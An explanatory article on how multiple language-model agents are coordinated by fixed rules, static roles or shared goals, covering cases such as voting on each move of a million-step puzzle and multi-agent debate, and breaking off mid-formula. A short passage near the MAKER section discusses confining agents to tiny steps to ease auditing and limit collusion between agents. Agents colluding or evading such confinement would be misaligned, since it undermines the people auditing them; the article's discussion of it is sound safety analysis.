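# Coordinating language model agents by fixed rules, static roles and shared goals

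## What agents must coordinate, and three ways to arrange it

A language model agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, picks an action such as editing a file or searching the web, gets the result, and picks again. Developers now often put several agents on one job because a group can work on many parts at once and take in more material than a single model can. The benefit depends on the agents coordinating so that they don't interfere with each other, duplicate work, or leave parts of the job undone.

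Designers can arrange this in three ways. They can set a fixed rule, a procedure that determines before the run which agent acts when, on what input, or how to combine the agents' outputs. They can give each agent a static role, which is one kind of work it does throughout the run. Or they can use shared-goal coordination, in which all the agents have the same objective and each chooses its own actions by predicting the task and the other agents. Most real systems combine the three.

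In classic multi-agent systems, which predate language models, programmers explicitly wrote each agent's beliefs, goals and plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the present design, which is built around a language model and to which the designer adds a profile (a description of who the agent should act as), a memory, a way of planning, and tools. Most of the agent's behaviour now comes from the model's training, and the designer steers it with text. The instruction "you are the reviewer" therefore makes the agent more likely to behave like a reviewer, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

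### How two competent agents fail together

Two agents that would each do a job well alone can still do it badly together. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) isolates this effect by giving pairs of agents only tasks that one agent can finish alone, so any loss in performance comes from coordination. The basic problem is that each agent works only from its own context, meaning the text it has read and written. If agent A decides to rename a function, agent B cannot find out until A writes the decision somewhere B will look, and by then B may be halfway through a change that uses the old name.

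Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five identical agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. The experimenters assigned every task in advance to some teams and let the agents in others claim tasks and message each other. The self-organising agents sometimes edited the same file at the same time and lost one version without warning. They also rewrote files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. Their runs had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 when tasks were assigned.

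They were also slow. The median speed-up over a single agent was 1.36 with assigned tasks and 0.88 without, so the typical self-organising team took longer than one agent working alone. Some of the shortfall arises because part of the work can't run in parallel, however well the agents coordinate. Amdahl's law caps the speed-up from s workers at 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. At p = 0.9, five agents can be at most about 3.6 times as fast as one, and at p = 0.5, adding agents can never more than double the speed. But both conditions used the same models and had the same cap, so the gap between them must come from how the agents divided the work.

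A drawback of assigning tasks in advance was that no other agent could take over a slow agent's tasks. The slowest agent trailed the average by a median of 2.64 seconds a round, against 1.42 seconds in the self-organising teams. That delay is minor compared with fifteen failed tests, but it might not be if agents stalled for an hour.

Incompatible guesses are harder to catch than clashing edits, which at least leave traces. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work side by side, notes that two sets of changes can merge without conflict and still rest on contradictory assumptions. It also records cases where one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and its partner carried on as though nobody were doing it. Copies of one model also tend to guess alike. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents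 that started together gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name. Guessing alike helps when agents must make the same choice, such as a file format, and hurts when they must take on different tasks.

Researchers disagree about how easily coordination failures can be fixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues (2025) of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. The study often found little gain over a single agent, and it sorted the failures into fourteen types. About 42% came from specification and system design, such as vague role definitions or the lack of a stopping rule, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that never arrived. Cemri and colleagues concluded that adjusting prompts would not cure these failures. *The Collaboration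 Tax*, however, reports that a simple fix can repair some of them, such as when an agent fails to ask its partner a question or repeats work its partner has already done. The two findings may be compatible, because a pair of agents on a task that either could finish alone has much less to keep track of than a framework of many specialised agents.

### One program, three arrangements

Suppose a small program records a shop's sales. Its parser file reads the amounts, its report file prints them on screen, and its export file writes them out for the accountant. The owner wants two changes. The parser should store whole cents instead of decimal euros, to avoid rounding errors, and the report should include a monthly total. Agents A and B will make these changes.

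Suppose first that the designer imposes a locking rule. An agent must lock a file before changing it and release the lock after saving, and only one agent can hold a file's lock at a time. If A locks the parser and B locks the report, neither can overwrite the other's work, whoever the agents are and whatever they intend. But if B calculates the monthly total assuming the parser outputs euros, and A changes the parser to output cents, the total will be a hundred times too large. Human programmers have long had this problem. svnbook's *Version Control Basics*, from the manual for the version-control program Subversion, describes two colleagues who lock different files and make changes that are incompatible in meaning. The locks don't prevent this, and they give the colleagues a "false sense of security".

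With static roles, A is the writer and B is the reviewer. A makes both changes, B reads them and sends back objections, and A revises. Because one agent now decides the unit of money in both files, the error with the cents is less likely, and B is responsible for catching any mistakes A makes. The drawback is that one agent waits while the other works. This arrangement also includes a fixed rule that the writer goes first and no change goes in without approval. If the pair does well, that rule and the division of labour each deserve some of the credit, and an experiment that introduces both at once cannot separate their effects.

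The designer can instead give A and B a single instruction, that all tests must pass, and add new tests for the two changes. Nobody divides the work in advance, so both agents may start on the parser because its test comes first in the list. Two copies of the same model quite probably will. They can decide who does what by sending messages, but this takes time. The advantage is that either agent can take over the other's work if the other gets stuck.

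Then the export breaks. Its test should get 12.50 but gets 1250, because the parser now returns amounts in cents. The export isn't on anyone's list because the owner never mentioned it.

The locking rule lets either agent lock the export file and repair it, and it prevents both from doing so at the same time. It doesn't require either agent to make the repair, so if both consider their own part finished, the failure remains.

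With A as writer and B as reviewer, the outcome depends on how the designer worded their roles before anyone knew the export would break. If B's role is only to read the changed files, B never opens the export. If B's role includes running every test, B finds the failure but has no permission to edit, so it must pass the problem to A, whose assignment may not cover the fix.

Under the shared goal, both agents are responsible for the failure as soon as the test fails, so there is no gap, but they may both repair it. A makes the export divide every amount by 100. B makes the parser convert amounts to euros before passing them to the export. Each repair works by itself, but they touch different files, so they merge without a conflict and the export now writes 0.125. If someone tests the merged version, the failure shows up again and the agents get another try, which neither the lock nor the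 roles provide on their own.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes a much larger project that ran into the same kind of trouble. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Each agent claimed a task by writing a lock file named after it. Test suites served as the common goal, a few agents had standing roles such as documentation or removing duplicate code, and no lead agent assigned work. The locks worked well at first, partly because the agents had many separate failing tests to choose from. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, was one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler compiled a random remainder.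 Different agents then hit different bugs, and the team could make progress again.

### Rules, roles and models in one notation

The names for these arrangements come from *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025), a survey that distinguishes rule-based, role-based and model-based strategies. In its notation, each agent a_i has an objective o_i, and the system has a collective set of goals, O_collab. When agents cooperate, the collective set is the union of their individual objectives: O_collab = o_1 ∪ o_2 ∪ … ∪ o_n.

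A strategy is rule-based if predefined rules strictly control how the agents interact. This definition doesn't specify what each o_i contains. In a role-based strategy, each agent works on a segment of the collective goal, o_i ⊂ O_collab, usually one that matches its expertise. Assigning roles this way assumes that the segments together cover the whole goal, but the broken export shows how they might not. A working export belongs to O_collab because the owner wants one, but it may be in neither the writer's segment nor the reviewer's, in which case the union of the o_i falls short of O_collab.

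In Tran and colleagues' "model-based" class, the model is a predictive one, distinct from the language model that every agent contains. Each agent estimates what is likely to happen, given its uncertain view of the situation and the team's shared goals, and acts on the estimate. This may include theory of mind, or inferring what another agent knows, believes or intends. The class therefore combines a common goal, where every o_i is in effect the whole of O_collab, with a predictive model of the situation and of teammates. Either can be present without the other. In Chameleon, a party game the survey uses as an example, players try to work out each other's aims while one of them bluffs, so they make many predictions but don't all share a goal. Carlini's agents had a common goal, but they could communicate only through the files and mostly took whatever problem looked most obvious next. A good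 result from a "model-based" team could be due to either the shared goal or the predictions.

The table sets out what each arrangement assumes, followed by the advantages and drawbacks that Tran and colleagues list.

| | Fixed rules | Static roles | Shared goal ("model-based") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumption about goals | Very little: agents with different goals can follow the same rule | The goal splits into parts that cover it, and each agent pursues its part | Every agent pursues the whole goal |
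| Assumption about behaviour | Agents obey, and the designer foresaw the situations that arise | Each agent keeps to its job, does it well and hands on usable work | Agents predict the situation and each other well enough to choose compatible actions |
| Advantages in the survey | Efficient, predictable, consistent and fair | Modular and reusable; draws on each agent's expertise | Adapts to changing environments; copes with uncertainty |
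| Drawbacks in the survey | Adapts poorly to the unexpected; hard to scale to complex tasks | Rigid; performance depends on the connections between agents | Complex to build; computationally expensive |

The survey likewise recommends rules for work with a strict procedure, roles for structured work that needs specialists, and model-based strategies for uncertain or changing conditions. This is plausible, but the survey generalises from separate papers on separate tasks, and its claims still need checking against the cases. Some already look doubtful. Telling two language model agents in a single sentence to make all tests pass is about the least work to set up of any arrangement, though the same may not be true of systems with explicit probability models. The drawback comes later, during the run. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that in self-organising teams the amount of text the models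 processed grew faster than the speed-up on every kind of task they tried.

An arrangement can reduce an agent's autonomy, the system's adaptability, or both. Autonomy is the range of decisions left to the agent: what to do, when, with whom, and whether to take part. Adaptability is how well the system keeps working when the task, the team or a partner differs from what the designer foresaw. Händler (2023), in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, sees a trade-off between freedom and control. A tightly controlled system may lack the flexibility to handle new situations, and a highly autonomous one may stray from its purpose. He grades systems as static, adaptive or self-organising, separately on twelve aspects of their design, because a team can be free in one aspect and constrained in another. In the example, the lock restricts when an agent may edit a file but not what it does there, while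 the reviewer's role mainly restricts what the agent does.

More autonomy does not necessarily make agents more adaptable. The agents stuck on the Linux kernel had plenty of freedom, and all used it in the same way. The locking rule adapts very well to changes in the agents, working as before if B is swapped for a different model or a third agent is added, but it cannot handle a change in the task.

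Many current systems have little autonomy to begin with. Bădică and colleagues report a complaint from the older field that much of what people now call a multi-agent system lacks genuine autonomy. A reviewer that runs when called and returns a list of objections is closer to a software tool than to a colleague, which may be why it works. Anthropic observes that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers. Rules and roles both push a team towards tool-like interactions.

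### Who talks to whom is a separate choice

The arrangement is distinct from the communication structure, which is the pattern of who exchanges messages with whom. Tran and colleagues cover communication structure separately and distinguish centralised structures, where everything passes through one hub; decentralised ones, where agents talk directly to their peers; and hierarchical ones, where agents sit in layers and mostly talk within their own layer or to the next. A centralised system is simple to build and allocates resources well, but the whole system may collapse if the hub fails. A decentralised system can keep working when some agents drop out, but it needs many more messages. Connecting sixteen agents to a hub takes 16 links, while connecting every pair directly takes 120.

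Any of the three arrangements can use any of these communication structures. The writer and the reviewer can write to each other or report to a lead agent. Locks can be kept in a shared folder, or one agent can grant them on request. The survey's table of strategies combines roles with communication structure when it describes the role-based kind by "distinct predefined roles or communication structure". Mieczkowski and colleagues call their two conditions centralised and decentralised, but they changed who assigned the tasks, so their 19 failed tests against 4 are best read as a finding about assignment.

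Anthropic varied both roles and hierarchy in one experiment, in which swarms of agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms were told only to form teams and work together, some were given a list of the types of team to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned work to all the others. The arrangement made little difference, but this is weak evidence against roles or hierarchy because all the games were bad, which left little room for one arrangement to beat another.

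### Roles and joint goals before language models

Roles entered the design of agent systems in the 1990s. Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny (1999), in *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, proposed designing such a system like an organisation, by first describing its positions and then deciding who fills them. A year later they named the method Gaia, in *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000). A role in Gaia has three attributes. Its responsibilities include things the agent must bring about and conditions it must always maintain. Its permissions determine what information it may read or change, and its protocols are fixed patterns for interacting with other roles. The running example is a coffee filler, who must refill the pot whenever it is empty and tell the workers, must never let the stock run out, and may read the pot's status and change the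 stock figure.

This is much more precise than "you are the reviewer". If the reviewer in the shop example had a standing responsibility to ensure that no previously passing test fails, B would have been responsible for the broken export even if no one had thought of the export in advance. B's permissions would determine whether it could then repair the export. The method also separates roles from agents, so several agents can fill one role in turn, and one agent can hold several roles. The static roles of language model teams are narrower because they tie one kind of work to one agent for the whole run.

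Wooldridge and colleagues explicitly assumed a system of fewer than a hundred agents that works toward some overall measure of quality, and they excluded true conflict between the agents. APICe's *Gaia*, a short reference article on the method, adds that the original version was for closed systems whose agents are benevolent and willing to collaborate, and that an extended version later addressed open systems.

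The theory of shared goals is older still. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) and *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) both compare ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by obeying the rules of the road (multi-agent research calls such standing rules social laws), but this is not teamwork, whereas driving in a convoy is. Suppose A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does, but the convoy can still fail. If A realises that he does not know the way, nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding off. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B has recognised the road, and drive on.

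Levesque and colleagues address this by defining joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal when they mutually believe that it is not yet achieved (each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on) and mutually believe that both want it. Each must also keep at least a "weak goal" until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, is impossible, or no longer has a reason. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal itself, or if it has privately discovered that the goal is achieved or out of reach and is trying to tell its partner. This definition creates a duty to communicate, because an agent that makes such a discovery may stop pursuing the goal but must tell the other. B must therefore signal when he knows the way, and A must assume that B is still following until B signals.

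Two agents that are each told to make all tests pass have identical intentions but no commitment to each other, as in the failed convoy. If B discovers that the export's test can never pass, because it demands a format the accountant no longer uses, B may drop it without telling A, who then spends another hour on it. A designer can add an instruction to report such discoveries, which adds a fixed rule to the shared goal. The agent that receives the report must also take it into account. Levesque and colleagues assumed for simplicity that agents can always reach the right mutual belief in the end, but some agents in *CooperBench* failed to do so and carried on as if they had never received their partner's announcement.

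## Fixed rules: voting on every move of a million-step puzzle

Announcements help only if partners act on them. A fixed rule can make many of them unnecessary, because each agent knows in advance what the others will not do, but the rule limits that agent too. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) worked out how much freedom agents lose under such rules. They were thinking of a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A single programmer could plan every robot's movements, but would have to start again whenever a robot joined or left. Unrestricted robots would have to negotiate, or appeal to a central controller, at nearly every step. A social law is a compromise between these two approaches. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, none will meet another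 head-on, and programmers can otherwise plan as they like.

In their model, a constraint forbids an action a in every state where a condition φ holds. A social law is a set of such constraints, at most one for each action. The designer also chooses focal states, which an agent may start from or want to reach, such as standing at a particular shelf. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail this test by forbidding too little, so that other agents can block the plan, or by forbidding so much that no legal plan remains.

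The locking rule for the shop's program is a social law, but it isn't useful by this definition, because B has no plan that guarantees a correct monthly total whatever A does to the parser.

Shoham and Tennenholtz applied the idea to robots on a floor of n × n cells, where two robots in one cell count as a collision. Their first traffic law, for robots that cannot sense one another, requires all of them to keep moving along a single loop through every cell. The robots never collide, and each eventually reaches every cell, but on a floor of 100 × 100 cells, a robot that needs to reach the cell just behind it has to travel 9,999 steps.

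The second traffic law assumes that robots can sense others one cell away. It lays a coarse grid of one-way roads over the floor, lets robots enter junctions in order of arrival, and prescribes how they move inside each block between the roads. If there are few robots compared with the width of the floor, a trip that would take t steps on an empty floor can be completed in at most about t + 2n steps, so a trip of length n takes at most about three times as long. This limited sensing let the designers restore most of the robots' freedom, including the choice of destinations and the order in which to visit them, while still ruling out collisions.

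Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the number of states. The problem can be solved in polynomial time when an agent's state splits into separate components and only a few laws affect each. For example, a robot's location depends on traffic laws but not on a law about shutting windows. It can also be solved in polynomial time when each state has few possible transitions, there are few focal states, and short plans with predictable steps connect them. The designer solves the problem only once, before the robots start, so a slow search may be acceptable.

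When several laws would be useful in the same setting, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend the one that constrains the agents least, because it leaves an agent the most room to adapt when its abilities or goals change. All of this assumes that the agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different designers build the agents, it may be irrational for the agents to follow some laws. A language model can also break a rule by mistake, even when it has no reason to break it. One remedy is to leave each agent so little to do that ordinary code can enforce the rule.

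### One move per agent

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach close to its limit. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests by Apple researchers, leading models that wrote out the whole solution did well up to five or six disks and almost always failed beyond that. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would score very well on most tests, but it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row.

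In MAKER, each agent makes a single move. Its prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, and a program passes both to the next agent, which sees no earlier history. This keeps the prompts short, which helps because models become less reliable as the text they work from grows.

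Several agents answer the same prompt without seeing one another's replies. The program counts identical answers and accepts the first to lead every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k at 3, so every move needed at least three answers.

Before counting the answers, the program also discards any that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. At step 539,011 of one test, for example, an agent treated disk 2 as movable even though disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three possible moves, although it had been told there would be only one, and repeated itself until it reached the test's 2,048-token limit.

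Meyerson and colleagues chose the model mostly on price. They measured the error rates of several models on random samples of moves and projected the cost of the full puzzle. Some small models without extended reasoning were about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models, and the error rate per move barely changed with more disks. OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors, but its small gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest projected cost among the proprietary models, thousands of dollars below the others. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper, but the service that ran it was less reliable. With gpt-4.1-mini, the full run took more than three million model calls and finished without a wrong move.

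### Why a lead of three was enough

Suppose that each answer is independently right with probability p, and that all wrong answers are identical and have probability q = 1 − p. The vote ends when the right answer is k votes ahead or k votes behind. If the right answer wins a sequence containing j wrong votes, the sequence also contains j + k right votes, so its probability is p^(j+k) × q^j. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability q^(j+k) × p^j.

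The original is (p/q)^k times as likely as its mirror image, whatever j is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one mirror image, so overall the right answer is (p/q)^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One of the two must win in the end, so their chances add up to 1, and

P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The puzzle requires all s moves to be right, so the chance of solving it is this expression raised to the power s. The table gives this chance for p = 0.99 and s = 1,048,575. The last column uses the average length of such a vote, about k/(2p − 1) answers.

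| Lead required (k) | Chance that the vote picks a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.14 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.21 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.28 million |

Raising the required lead k from 3 votes to 4 takes a third more calls and raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At p = 0.99, one more vote of lead is enough for a task 99 times as long with the same chance of a perfect run. MAKER could use k = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini is more accurate than this example assumes. For a 95% chance of a perfect run at k = 3, at most about 0.36% of single answers can be wrong.

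Voting would be far less efficient if each agent made many moves at once. At p = 0.99, an agent gets 100 moves in a row right 37% of the time, but 1,000 in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts. Answers that long would hardly ever agree, so collecting enough matching votes would take an enormous number of calls. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent. Voting would therefore lose most of its benefit if the task were not divided into single moves.

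### When the votes are wrong together

The formula assumes a single rival answer, which is the worst case for a given p, because wrong votes that split among several answers are easier to beat. With more than two candidates, the right answer doesn't need a majority. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, in plain votes, the right answer wins in the long run if it is more likely than each of the others. If any wrong answer is more likely, adding votes eventually makes failure certain. With two candidates and p = 0.4, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance at k = 3 and under 2% at k = 10.

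Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong twice. This is good evidence that most errors were random. But the test could easily have missed rare moves that the model nearly always gets wrong, since a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move.

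The full run contained such trouble spots. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when the program discarded both kinds. Discarding these answers therefore helped mainly by removing errors that agents tended to share.

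The hardest move was step 10,241, which took 18 votes. The third peg had disk 2 on top and disk 14 at the bottom, but some agents read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the program counted their votes as two separate answers. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew extra votes afterwards.

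The same voting rule can fail on a less uniform puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested one-move agents with a lead of three votes on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces must change places by sliding and jumping. They too gave the agents the strategy. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 100% of runs with n = 14 and 96% with n = 16, but in none with n = 15. It failed there because it got a few hard moves wrong more than half the time, so the vote settled on the wrong answer. Since each agent sees only the current position, no later agent can discover or undo the mistake. Length cannot explain the failure, because the n = 15 puzzle takes only 255 moves, compared with about a million for MAKER's puzzle.

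Pushkin and Abbé relaxed the isolation by giving agents back a little of the context that MAKER had taken from them. Their system accepts a move at once if all the first answers agree. If they disagree, it asks agents to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and tallies the current move that each longer answer implies. An agent that looks ahead can notice that a bad move leads to a contradiction and correct the error. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved all its runs with n = 15. But the system still accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it.

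Even a modest tendency for attempts to fail together limits what voting can achieve. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the example of a ledger entry that a model gets wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12 between attempts. If the correlation comes from occasional cases in which every attempt fails, no number of votes can reduce the error rate below about 0.7%. At that rate, a task of 1,000 such steps would succeed less than once in a thousand tries.

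Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using different models to make errors less alike, and Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves. Such variety doesn't always help on other tasks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving voters different strategies for competition mathematics, which should have made their errors less alike, did not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

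### What the agents could not decide

A MAKER agent can't choose its strategy, the size of its task, whether to take part, or what happens to its answer. It can't write to other agents, use tools or question the position it receives. MAKER resembles the traffic law that sends every robot round the same loop, because only one answer at each step complies with the instructions. The designers chose the strategy and the division into steps, and voting kept chance errors from spoiling the plan. Supplying the strategy alone was not enough. Pushkin and Abbé note that it had barely helped single models in the earlier tests.

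One criticism is that the puzzle doesn't need a million model calls, because a short program solves it. Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2025 report that the models which fail at writing out the moves can write that program. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they used the puzzle to test whether models can carry out very long tasks, not to get its solution. Another objection is that real work usually tolerates a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical systems do not, and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems designers might otherwise overlook. They supplied the strategy so that they could test execution separately from planning, and they add that models usually suggest the same strategy when given none. These replies are fair, but they narrow what the result shows. The laboratory's own announcement, Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as "flawless execution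 of a known plan" and names planning as the next step.

Meyerson and colleagues also argue more generally for taking discretion away from agents. They advise against giving agents jobs modelled on human ones, because many interchangeable agents can repeat and check a tiny task. They also expect safety benefits, because an agent that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit, separate agents have less opportunity to collude, and small models may be less dangerous than large ones. The puzzle did not test these safety claims, because no agent had anything to gain from misbehaving. Narrow tasks also have a safety drawback, because an agent that sees one harmless-looking step cannot object to a harmful plan, which leaves responsibility for the plan entirely with whoever divides up the work.

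### Tasks that nobody has cut up in advance

For most jobs, no one can list the steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at having agents break up the problem themselves, using multiplication of large numbers. Agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, other agents vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each part down to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Multiplication is still a favourable case, because people have long known how to break it up and every part has one correct answer.

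*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to business tasks such as processing financial documents and routing customer enquiries. A planning component breaks the job into small actions, and several different models perform each one. The system groups their answers by meaning, since two correct summaries rarely use the same words, and collects more answers if the vote is close. Patel and colleagues, who work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, report a 14,700-fold gain in reliability. This is the ratio between a 5% error rate and 3.4 errors per million, the industrial standard that gives the system its name.

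Their proof assumes that separate calls make independent errors, which they justify partly by the use of different random seeds. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. When models stood in for individual voters, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, so repeating the question could not remove its errors. Using different models should help more than using different seeds, to the extent that the models don't make the same mistakes. Even then, voting on each action can't add an action that the plan left out.

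Another option is to wait to divide the task until the agents know more. *TaReD* (2026) describes a planner that first looks up what the available tools can do. If a task is compact enough, the planner carries it out directly. Otherwise, it splits the task into an ordered series of smaller ones and repeats the procedure on each. Unlike a fixed list of steps, this adapts to the task, but it leaves an agent to decide how to divide the work, which MAKER's designers did themselves. Voting on that decision is also harder than voting on a move in a puzzle, because several good divisions may split the vote and pieces from different divisions may not fit together.

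*A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) shows how much can depend on where a problem is split. The project turned a long mathematical argument into a computer-checkable proof by repeatedly breaking unproved statements into easier ones. The agent could prove a small, well-specified statement and split one that was too large, but a mathematician still had to decide where to split, which of several equivalent routes the existing library of proofs could support, and when to abandon a route. The paper presents this as a limitation of one system in mid-2026, when systems in this area were improving especially fast.

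## Fixed rules: debate rounds and majority votes

The voters in MAKER never see one another's answers. In multi-agent debate they do, and a fixed rule determines when they read them and how the group decides:

1. Each agent receives the same question and answers it alone.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, then writes a new answer. All agents do this at the same time, for a set number of rounds.
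3. A program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

An agent can keep or change its answer, but it can't choose whom to consult or when to stop.

The procedure goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The experiments mostly used three copies of the ChatGPT model of the time and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a vote without debate 69.0%, and debate 81.8%. On school mathematics the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the gap between voting and debate is within the margin of error. Sometimes every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not do. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better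 answers.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

Debate differs from using a single agent in that several agents attempt each question and then exchange answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effects of these two steps in *Debate or Vote* by also counting the votes before any exchange. They used two small open models and tested groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows average accuracy when every agent reads all the others' answers.

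| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Some results differ from the averages. Two rounds of debate among Qwen agents scored almost 3 points higher than the plain vote on commonsense questions, but 23 points lower on arithmetic. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within two points of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues ran.

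Part of the conflict with the 2023 results may come from how the answers were extracted. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers from free text, as Du and colleagues had done, debate beat voting on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told agents to write the final answer in a standard format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older method had marked many correct answers as wrong, which lowered voting's score more than debate's.

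### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents count answers but don't judge them. In effect, each agent holds a bag of coloured counters, with one colour for each possible answer, and draws its answer from the bag. After each round, it adds a counter of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

Suppose five identical agents each start with a bag of six counters for the right answer and four for a wrong one, giving each a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of the five answers are right. Adding one counter for each answer to a bag then gives nine right counters out of fifteen, which is again 60%. In a particular debate the share may rise to 11 in 15 or fall to 6 in 15, but the gains and losses cancel on average. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value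 always equals its present value.

The majority vote can still become less accurate after agents exchange answers. In this example, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% after one exchange. The agents are as accurate on average as before, but the same first answers, which may lean right or wrong by chance, have now influenced all five, so their errors cancel less well. The drop is larger when agents hold their first answers less firmly.

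The proof requires each agent's belief in the right answer to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail when they are arranged in a line or a ring and read only their neighbours. The proof also assumes that an answer has the same influence whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad, so it does not cover an agent that changes its answer because it found a mistake in its partner's reasoning.

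The measurements fit the theory only roughly. The average agent's accuracy barely changed over five rounds on most tests, but Qwen agents fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the published series for Qwen agents starts at 54%, although a single Qwen agent working alone scored 81%. If that series begins after the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, the exchange sharply lowered their accuracy.

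Choi and colleagues tried to make debate favour correct answers. When they prevented agents from changing a correct answer once they had given it, the accuracy of five-round debate among Qwen agents rose to 82.9%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. Two practical alternatives, which encouraged agents to adopt the majority's answer, raised accuracy to at most 76.3%, still slightly below that of a simple majority vote.

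Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the martingale as a special case and break down debate's advantage over a vote as

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L.

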